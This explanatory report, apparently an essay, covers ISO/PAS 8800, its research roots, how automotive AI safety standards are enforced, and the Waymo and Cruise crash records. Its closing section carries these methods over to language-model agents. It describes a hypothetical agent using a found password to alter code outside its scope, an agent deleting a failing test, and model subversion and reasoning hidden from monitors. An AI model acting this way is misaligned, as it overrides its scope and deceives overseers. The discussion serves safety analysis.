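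Within weeks, on 3 March, ISO received proposals to develop the same two parts as full International Standards, according to its *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) and the matching record for Part 2. It then abandoned both PAS proposals. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) shows that it abandoned the second on 16 March.

ISO registered both parts as new projects in the subcommittee's work programme on 7 October 2026, at stage 20.00. Drafting and voting are still to come. The public records give no reason for the switch to full standards, which raises the approval needed from a simple majority to two-thirds.

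The usual timeframe for a full standard is 36 months, according to ISO's February list. On that schedule, the two parts would appear in October 2029, almost five years after ISO/PAS 8800 and 17 years after Spanfelner and colleagues' paper. SOTIF took 41 months to go from a PAS to a full standard.

Even then, the first two parts may not contain the detail that the developer of a pedestrian detector needs. According to ISO, the requirements in Part 2 will not depend on any particular AI technology or application, and later parts can refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. ISO should then be able to update its machine-learning rules without reopening the general requirements, but the more detailed rules will probably take longer to arrive. Meanwhile, the same working group began a report in June 2026, ISO/AWI TR 25016, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases (ISO,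 2026).

### What became of the researchers' proposals

The table below compares eight proposals from the research literature with ISO/PAS 8800, based on the headings in ISO's free preview and on Hawkins's guide, which paraphrases many of the requirements. A match means that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject, but does not prove that the committee took the idea from a particular paper.

| Proposal | Closest match in ISO/PAS 8800 | Status |
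|---|---|---|
| Specify the training data and check the data against the specification (Salay and colleagues) | Dataset requirements and verification, Clause 11 | Normative |
| Write a partial specification where a complete one is impossible (Salay and Czarnecki) | Input space and refined safety requirements, Clause 9 | Normative, but with no fixed form of specification |
| Keep monitoring vehicles after release (Spanfelner and colleagues) | Field data and re-evaluation, Clause 14 | Normative |
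| Ask first whether machine learning is necessary (Salay and Czarnecki) | Justification of the chosen technology, Clause 10 | Normative, in a weaker form |
| State the intent of ISO 26262's techniques (Salay and colleagues) | Gap analysis of ISO 26262, Annex C | Informative |
| Require fault tolerance (Salay and colleagues) | Architectural measures, Annex G | Informative |
| Allow machine learning only in components (Salay and colleagues) | Identification of software units in neural networks, Annex F | Limit absent, related guidance informative |
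| Compare the failure rate with a rate agreed in advance (Spanfelner and colleagues) | Threshold design in Clause 9, pass/fail criteria in Clause 12 | Duty to set criteria normative, numerical values absent |

The match is loosest for stating intent. Annex C is a seven-page analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262, similar in kind to the one by Salay and colleagues, but its title does not show whether it restates each technique by its purpose. Salay and colleagues also wanted ISO to change ISO 26262 itself, and an informative annex to another document falls well short of that.

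Because the catalogue of architectural measures is only guidance, a developer could leave out redundancy altogether if the safety argument held without it.

Salay and colleagues considered the problem of end-to-end driving serious enough to recommend a restriction, but the committee seems to have taken a different approach. Annex F is about finding software units inside systems built from neural networks. If engineers can do this reliably, much of the case against end-to-end networks disappears, but the annex covers the problem in only three pages.

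### Researchers in the ISO working group

Burton is the clearest link between the research and ISO/PAS 8800. The University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) confirms that he convened the ISO working group and led the project. The published document includes a causal model of the kind he had proposed.

Simon Burton is hard to classify as either a researcher or an industry representative. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023), he spent 20 years in the car industry, most recently as director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch. He moved to Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, in September 2020, a year before ISO registered the project.

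Burton also wanted research to change how industries write standards. In the University of York's *Shaping the problems that need solving to enable the safe introduction*, he complains that structures have "become calcified", particularly in the language and setting of industry standards. He hoped a York research programme covering several industries could disrupt them.

The rest of the working group was also mixed. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells training in ISO/PAS 8800, says the group's experts came from industry and universities in 17 countries.

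Hawkins's role is less clear. He and his colleagues published AMLAS in 2021, the year the project began, and it covers many of the same data topics as the ISO document. BSI published his guide within two months of the ISO document. This is evidence that he helped companies apply the finished text, but not that he helped draft it.

### KI Absicherung

Research also reached the standards bodies through publicly funded programmes. The German project KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* says the carmakers' association, the VDA, started it, the federal economics ministry funded it, and 28 partners took part. Their task was to work out how a company could argue that an AI function in a highly automated car was safe, with pedestrian detection as the example.

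One group developed the detection algorithms and another generated synthetic images, including rare and difficult cases. A third group built and assessed methods for finding and reducing errors. The fourth, which included Fraunhofer IKS, tried to combine the results into a safety argument that would also show the remaining risks.

fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes some of the technical work. Researchers at fortiss, a Munich institute, looked for ways to measure whether a test dataset was complete. They also calculated how much an input could change before a network stopped detecting objects correctly.

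A fifth group managed the project and held discussions with standards bodies and certification authorities. Blank (2022), in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, describes the aim as an "industrial consensus" on method. ISO registered its own project nine months before KI Absicherung ended, and Fraunhofer IKS (2022) announced that Burton would speak about standardization "from the ISO perspective" at the final event. KI Absicherung therefore had a direct route to the ISO working group, but neither Fraunhofer IKS nor fortiss traces a particular result to a clause of ISO/PAS 8800.

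### Bosch's list of safety concerns

In January 2020, four Bosch engineers published *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), which lists problems that a safety argument for a neural network has to address. They define a "safety concern" as an underlying issue that may make a system less safe. Some concerns directly cause a functional insufficiency. Others make the network so opaque that engineers struggle to judge whether it is safe.

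| Concern | Example or explanation | Closest subject in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not represent the real world | The camera's angle varies between versions of a car | Dataset safety analysis |
| The world changes after training | New vehicles look different | Field data and re-training |
| Nobody can explain the network's behaviour | Engineers cannot trace an error to its cause in a fault tree | No heading of its own |
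| Behaviour in rare, critical situations is unknown | Test cars would have to drive an impractical distance to meet them by chance | Virtual and physical testing |
| Confidence scores are unreliable | The network gives a high score to an input far from its training data | Requirements to manage uncertainty |
| The network is brittle | Noise, or a pattern designed to deceive the network, changes its answer | No heading of its own |
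| Test data are too similar to training data | Test cars record the same streets several times | Independence of datasets |
| Labels are poor | Test results become misleading | Accuracy and correctness of data |
| Metrics ignore safety | A missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car | Safety-related performance |

Seven of the nine concerns have a recognizable counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800. The other two may come under Annex D, on safety-related properties. ISO's introduction also refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a report on the robustness of neural networks.

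Willers and colleagues explain why it is hard to test for rare situations. If developers add many dangerous scenarios to a test set, the set no longer resembles normal driving, so its error rate no longer estimates the rate on the road. A separate test set would avoid this, but developers would have to know which scenarios to include. A scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual to a network, because the network responds to pixel values rather than the scene's meaning.

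Willers and colleagues propose two steps for checking the data. Developers first list the conditions that matter, such as weather and road type, and check how often each appears in the dataset. They then analyse the images for gaps that the list would miss. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 similarly has developers look for defects in a dataset before writing its requirements.

The similarity is weak evidence that the Bosch list influenced ISO. Several of the concerns were already well known, and Willers and colleagues cite earlier research on them. A committee that had never seen the list could have arrived at most of the same subjects.

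*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) refines the earlier list and extends it to 14 concerns in four categories: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the network's characteristics, and how developers analyse and evaluate the network. Its main purpose is to organize the problems so that later work can solve them. ISO's working group was therefore writing requirements while researchers were still working out what those requirements had to address.

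### Did research shape the document, or did ISO record existing practice?

Standards committees often write down methods that companies already use, and some evidence suggests that this was true of ISO/PAS 8800. The original proposal, as ISO circulated it for comment, aimed to fill gaps in ISO 26262, harmonize annexes from two other ISO documents and build on ISO/IEC TR 5469. It did not mention any academic work. A later BSI project notice also says that ISO/PAS 8800 was inspired by TR 5469.

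But the industry does not seem to have had an established practice for the standards to record. Few practitioners in Borg and colleagues' survey thought their organizations were well prepared for machine learning. In 2019, the VDA's project set out to develop what Blank calls a "novel safety argumentation", which suggests that carmakers had not yet agreed on a method.

The evidence that research shaped the document is stronger, especially for the causal model. But much of this research came from the industry itself, particularly Bosch, so it would be misleading to describe the process as universities persuading reluctant companies.

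Research influenced which problems the document covers more than how strictly developers must deal with them. Most proposals to specify, justify or monitor something became requirements, but those that would have ruled out a design, made redundancy compulsory or fixed a number did not. Companies in the working group had an obvious interest in that outcome, since such rules could have excluded their products.

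A lack of evidence could explain it equally well. Salay and colleagues had not shown that end-to-end networks drive less safely, and nobody had found an error rate that would suit every use of AI in a car. The working group's drafts and comments might show which explanation is right, but ISO shares the full content of its projects only with committee members.

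## Who enforces the standards, and do they make vehicles safer?

A carmaker follows the three voluntary ISO documents because it fears losing a lawsuit, because a customer insists, or because a government wants similar evidence before allowing a car on the road.

### Contracts, courts and certificates

Carmakers buy much of their electronics from suppliers. ISO 26262 requires the two sides to sign a development interface agreement, which records who will do each safety activity and which documents they will exchange. Once the agreement is part of a purchase contract, a brake supplier that skips a required analysis breaches the contract, even if the law in its country doesn't require that analysis. The supplier then makes similar demands of its own suppliers, such as chipmakers.

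Courts use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In a case about an airbag that opened when a car drove over a pothole, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a carmaker must use the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible at the time of sale. Industry practice may fall short of that, so conforming to ISO 26262 helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

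Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. This presumption can apply to a breach of a binding vehicle regulation, but not to a departure from a voluntary ISO standard.

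Inspection companies and consultancies such as TÜV SÜD and exida issue certificates; ISO does not. The company being assessed pays for the assessment. For an ASIL D system, ISO 26262 requires an assessment by someone independent of the department that developed it, but that person may work for the same company, so an outside certificate is usually a commercial choice. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark, so a certificate for it can show only that a developer did the required work and made a reasonable argument.

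### Type approval and UN Regulation 157

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Many of the technical requirements are UN regulations made under a 1958 agreement, whose parties recognize one another's approvals. According to a European Commission proposal (2025), the EU's own approval system includes these regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

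UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first to cover a Level 3 system. It originally allowed a car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The German authority granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval in December 2021. An amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

Part of the regulation is a conventional performance requirement. If another vehicle cuts in front of the car, the original text requires the car to avoid a collision whenever:

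time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

*v* is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The first term is the time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just avoid a collision, and the second allows for a delay before braking. If the car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the vehicle cutting in, it must avoid a collision when the time to collision is more than 1.18 seconds, a gap of about 12 metres.

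The regulation also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis and development process, because no set of formulas could cover everything that happens on a motorway. The auditors must be competent to assess against ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448. The regulation does not require carmakers to conform to either document, but they have good reason to organize their evidence around both because their auditors will know them.

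The EU added its own rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers must set acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this figure through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series, limited for cars to 1,500 of each type a year. Driving 12 hours a day, 1,500 cars would need more than four and a half years to reach that total, so an authority has to approve the vehicle on other evidence.

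### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules, because its members belong to two different agreements:

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
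| Form of the rules | UN Regulation, with the draft number 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
| Support | Unanimous among those voting, more than half of the 62 parties | 13 countries, including the US, Canada and China |
| Do parties recognize one another's approvals? | Yes | No |
| Next step | Six months for objections | Each party starts its own legal process |

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to be in force within about a month. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for the regulation under the 1958 agreement. The notice opened the objection period on 30 July 2026, so the regulation will become binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

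The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test methods (including simulations) are credible, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform after release. It must also submit a safety case, which takes the place of a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

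Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Authorities will have to decide what evidence is enough to show this. Guidance on that evidence was still a draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) said a restructured version was expected for a meeting in September.

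A carmaker could use its assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 as the part of its safety case that covers trained components. An authority would then examine the argument and could refuse approval, so the argument would carry more weight than a company's own claim of conformity. But two authorities could reach different conclusions about similar arguments, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval would also be valid in the other's country.

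Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards whose technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4 are more detailed than those in the shared text.

### Self-certification in the United States

No US authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The federal standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none requires conformity with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800.

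Much of NHTSA's work on automated vehicles has examined whether old rules fit new designs. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of 81 federal standards to find where vehicles with automated driving systems might have trouble showing that they comply. For instance, testers cannot follow a procedure that requires the driver to press the brake pedal if the car has no pedals.

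The American vote for the UN rules did not change US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a global regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft would conflict with existing federal standards and how it would affect innovation.

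### Vehicles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU laws. The pedestrian detector in an emergency brake could easily fit that description. High-risk systems must normally meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

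Article 2(2) makes an exception for products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's main regulations on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems in these products, and the high-risk requirements are not among them. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles.

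The Act therefore does not directly require a carmaker to meet the high-risk data requirements for its pedestrian detector. That duty will apply only if the Commission writes it into vehicle law. According to the Act's recitals, legislators wanted to avoid interfering with the approval and enforcement systems these industries already have.

ISO/PAS 8800 has limited legal value in Europe. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO/PAS 8800 is not a harmonized standard, and those requirements do not apply directly to cars. Its influence on approval depends on whether the Commission or the type-approval authorities choose to rely on it.

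### ISO/PAS 8800 in use

Few people have published accounts of applying ISO/PAS 8800. In the battery study described earlier, Skoglund and colleagues treated the charge estimator as a kind of sensor and took the typical sensor failures from ISO 26262: readings that are out of range, offset, stuck or oscillating. They then assigned each countermeasure either to the conventional monitor, under ISO 26262, or to the AI model, under ISO/PAS 8800.

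They also tested how the model reacts to faulty inputs. The model is a neural network that estimates the battery's charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, each stored as 64 binary digits, or bits. The researchers held one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the resulting estimates with the original estimates. They excluded the first two bits, which left 372 combinations of input, bit and value.

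Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature faults. Holding bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the distorted temperature data affected the estimates least. An engineer could not have predicted this from the size of the input error, because the effect on the estimates depends on how much weight the network gives each input.

Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor must detect such faults, but they had not yet tested it. The monitor also uses voltage and temperature, so if it shares the model's voltage sensor, the fault that causes the model's largest errors could cause errors in the monitor too. The test data came from discharging batteries, whereas the main hazard is overcharging. The study also sets no limit on estimation error, so its results show how sensitive the estimator is to faults but not whether it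 is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 helped the engineers divide the work, but they still needed an error limit set at the vehicle level.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 paper from Qualcomm, examines a component of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the component mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving where it is unsafe. The analysts rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. The ratings add up to 6, which gives QM, so the component needed no special safety measures.

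Under ISO 21448, however, a hazard needs further assessment if its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero, even if the situation is rare. The engineers therefore evaluated the same component for SOTIF and used ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements for it. These include combining satellite positioning, camera and radar, and asking the driver to take over if the component's confidence falls below 0.80.

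The derivation is a useful example of turning a broad goal into testable requirements, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. Under one requirement, the component must be 99% accurate and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Under another, it must calculate its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time.

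The paper's example of a risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the target, at most one in 1,000 of these errors could lead to an undesired event. The paper offers no evidence for that fraction, although it tells developers to measure the resulting risk and tighten the requirements if necessary. It presents the requirements as a proof of concept and reports no tests of them. Werling and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks this kind of conversion from vehicle risk to component performance.

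Both of these studies applied the document to a single design. Carmakers also want to update their software continually, with automated tools that build, test and release each change. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines how companies combine that way of working with ISO/PAS 8800. It is based on interviews with 12 people, and six others evaluated the resulting recommendations.

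Some interviewees knew the document, but the thesis found that companies largely lacked a formal process for conforming to it. Conformity is voluntary, and one interviewee pointed out that the requirements will change as outsiders criticize them. A company that invests in conformity now may have to repeat the work for the new ISO 8800 series.

Several interviewees described older standards as a burden too. One said that teams sometimes write the code before doing the hazard analysis. Another said it makes no sense to compile a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and claimed that companies declare conformity with ISO 26262 without fully practising it. These are individual accounts, mostly from Sweden and Germany, and the thesis did not check them against company records. Even so, they give reason not to treat a declaration of conformity as proof that the work was done.

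Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld attribute part of the problem to the V-model, which they consider too sequential for frequent updates. This criticism is only partly fair to ISO/PAS 8800, whose life cycle is iterative. The harder problem is how much evidence each small change needs. Their thesis recommends regular conformity checks during development and fewer variants of each vehicle, since every variant needs testing. They also made a guide to where AI tools could help. Interviewees saw the most scope for automation in managing data and the least in writing safety requirements. They wanted a person involved in all five of the clauses they considered.

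### Waymo's crash record

Safety processes are worthwhile only if they reduce harm on the road. The best public crash data on driverless cars come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel through January 2025.

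The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that NHTSA requires, and estimated human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same areas. Among their results were:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, vehicles colliding at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
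| Airbag deployment, vehicles colliding at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. The distance is only about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for fatal crashes, so the study cannot establish whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo employees did the analysis, and a fair benchmark is difficult because police records miss some human crashes. But anyone can check the crash reports, and the benchmark alone is unlikely to explain such a large advantage in injury crashes.

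The study provides almost no evidence about whether ISO/PAS 8800 makes vehicles safer. ISO published that document in December 2024, after Waymo had driven nearly all of the miles. The cars also had laser scanners, detailed maps, remote staff and a limited service area, any of which could have prevented crashes. Human drivers are a sensible comparison for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but to learn what a standard contributes, researchers would need to compare Waymo with a similar company that did not use the standard.

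### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph, leaving her seriously injured.

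Cruise commissioned a technical investigation from the engineering firm Exponent, which found that a side camera had a view of the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track her as a person. In SOTIF terms, this was a performance insufficiency. The specification was also poor, because pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions but not when someone might be under the car.

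California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars, and lost its chief executive in November. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

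Cruise, like Uber in Tempe, faced consequences only after someone had been hurt. The authorities acted against a dangerous vehicle and misleading reports, without needing to decide whether Cruise had followed an ISO standard. One crash also cannot show whether a standard works, because a vehicle that conforms to ISO 21448 can still crash, and if Cruise had not conformed, nobody could be sure that doing so would have prevented the accident.

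### A study that could isolate the effect

A useful study would compare one function, such as automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, at several carmakers before and after they adopted ISO/PAS 8800. Including carmakers that had not yet adopted it would show how much braking systems were improving anyway. The adoption dates should depend on something other than the companies' own choice, such as a customer's deadline, because careful companies may adopt the standard early and would have built safer cars without it.

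Even a substantial effect would take a lot of driving to detect. Suppose the standard reduces a certain type of crash by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need enough crashes in the two groups, *a* and *b*, to satisfy:

1/*a* + 1/*b* ≤ (ln 0.8)² / (1.96 + 0.84)²

If both groups drive the same distance, this requires about 355 crashes in the comparison group and 284 in the other. At one crash per million miles in the comparison group, each group would have to drive about 355 million miles. Ordinary cars with driver assistance cover that distance quickly. The number of carmakers limits the comparison more, because cars from one company share its engineers, suppliers and practices, so they are not independent evidence about the standard.

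Researchers could get earlier results from independent track tests and from reports of needless braking, which are more common than injuries. They would also need to know what each company had done, which a declaration of conformity may not reveal. If the Chalmers thesis is right that companies have hardly begun to apply the document formally, there may be too few adopters to study yet.

### Koopman's criticisms and UL 4600

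Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticized the content of the car industry's standards and the fact that American companies are allowed to ignore them. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the lawyer William Widen argue that the standards focus on reducing risk from hazards engineers have identified, and keep assumptions from when a person supervised the vehicle. For example, ISO 26262's controllability rating depends on what a driver can do.

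Koopman and Widen also think safety requires more than an acceptable overall risk. Suppose human drivers in a city cause ten deaths a year, two of them pedestrians, and robotaxis driving the same distance would cause five, four of them pedestrians. The robotaxis would halve total deaths but double the risk to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen would also require the cars to obey traffic law, avoid negligent driving and respect ethical limits, even when breaking one of these constraints would not raise the average risk.

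Koopman applied similar reasoning to Cruise in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He looked beyond the failure to recognize the woman's legs and questioned the idea that a car becomes safe by reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping at the roadside. After a collision, a car may be safest staying still until someone has checked the scene. He also criticized the company's handling of the crash, which more testing of the pedestrian detector would not have improved.

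Philip Koopman was the lead author of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 by UL, an American safety organization. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including maintenance, remote support and the people who interact with it. The standard gives developers long lists of hazards and weaknesses to consider, and lets them use any method they can justify. An assessor independent of the developers must then check the case.

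UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case remain true. If one claim is that a car needs to brake hard for an undetected pedestrian no more than once in a million miles, the company has to count such events. A higher rate shows that part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. But like ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 does not set an overall level of acceptable risk.

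Defenders of process standards reply that a safety case is only as good as the engineering behind it. No practical amount of driving will reveal a software fault that occurs once in a billion hours, so companies need disciplined design, reviews and code testing to prevent such faults. Detailed requirements also let an assessor notice a missing analysis that a persuasive argument could hide.

The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports this concern. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious fire hazards. Chen and colleagues make the opposite point about end-to-end driving networks, saying that developers cannot rely on standards alone because no validated ones exist.

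The two approaches are compatible. UL 4600 lets developers use work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence, and ISO/PAS 8800 has its own assurance argument and requires field data. Koopman's criticism is stronger on enforcement, because a company in the United States can still choose to follow none of these documents. The UN rules of 2026 will require an audited process, a safety case and reports on how the vehicles perform, wherever the rules become binding. If authorities publish those reports in a comparable form, researchers could check whether the cars with the most convincing safety cases crash less often.

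## Which methods carry over to general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can write software in one product and answer medical questions in another. Its supplier knows few of the products that will use it in advance, and no authority approves it for all of them the way a government approves a type of car. Engineers can still apply several methods from the car standards to it, because those methods do not depend on roads or drivers.

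Suppose a company lets a language-model agent edit its code. An agent uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Staff give the agent a task and a scope, meaning the only files, accounts and tools it may use.

### Harm without a fault

Staff ask the agent to repair a payment program that fails a test. The cause lies in another team's code, which is out of scope. The agent finds a password in a settings file, logs in to the other team's system and changes the code there.

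No program malfunctioned, so the incident fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262. The functional insufficiency is the agent's tendency to finish a task without permission. The triggering condition is that the permitted route is blocked and the agent can access a working password.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of weakness. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model pushed ahead on tasks without asking the user and sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

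The four areas of ISO 21448 also fit an earlier episode at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. In SOTIF terms, the staff moved some scenarios from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous), and the company then tried to move them to Area 1 (known and not hazardous).

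The category therefore carries over with little change, but it depends on somebody having stated the intended behaviour. An instruction such as "Repair the program" states it only loosely. If the agent deletes the failing test, engineers could blame the specification, because nobody prohibited deletion, or the model's performance, because the model should have understood the request. They would write clearer instructions in the first case and look for a better model in the second.

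### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up the assurance argument, also called the safety case. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which is close to ISO 26262's "absence of unreasonable risk".

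For the code agent, an inability argument might be that its account cannot open the other team's system. A control argument might be that a separate program blocks the attempt. Engineers can support both with conventional tests. A trustworthiness argument might be that the agent would ask first even if nothing stopped it. This argument depends on the trained model and is much harder to support.

The University of York's BIG argument (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, covers both narrow AI and frontier models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Its documented link to automotive work is indirect. The argument builds on AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning components, and York researchers had tried out some of the ideas behind AMLAS with Bosch on pedestrian detection.

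*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a reassessment of frontier safety cases, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A stop-sign detector has one main context, but a language model may have thousands, so its supplier must either limit the safety case to a few or make a claim broad enough to cover them all.

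OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, focuses more narrowly on training runs. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It does not mention cars in that comparison, so the similarity to ISO/PAS 8800 does not show that OpenAI drew on the standard.

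*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The dissent report has the same purpose as the defeaters in Assurance 2.0.

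The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process for the other stages, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before external release.

Outside assessors will examine part of the evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms under which a team of six from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

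- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

The second and third claims rely on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of observed attempts would be weak evidence that it had made none. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Assessments under ISO 26262 normally remain private, so frontier practice could become more open than automotive practice on this point.

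### The safety element out of context

A chipmaker often develops a processor before it knows which cars will use it. Under ISO 26262, the chipmaker can treat the processor as a "safety element out of context". It assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, develops the chip to meet them and records the assumptions in a safety manual. It might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding.

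Each customer must then check every assumption against its own design. If a brake supplier's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the supplier can fit a faster one, ask for a different chip or show that the delay is harmless in its brakes. The chipmaker does its safety work once, and the customer remains responsible for the complete system.

The supplier of a language model is in a similar position. For the code agent, its assumptions and the company's checks might look like this:

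| Supplier's assumption | Company's check |
|---|---|
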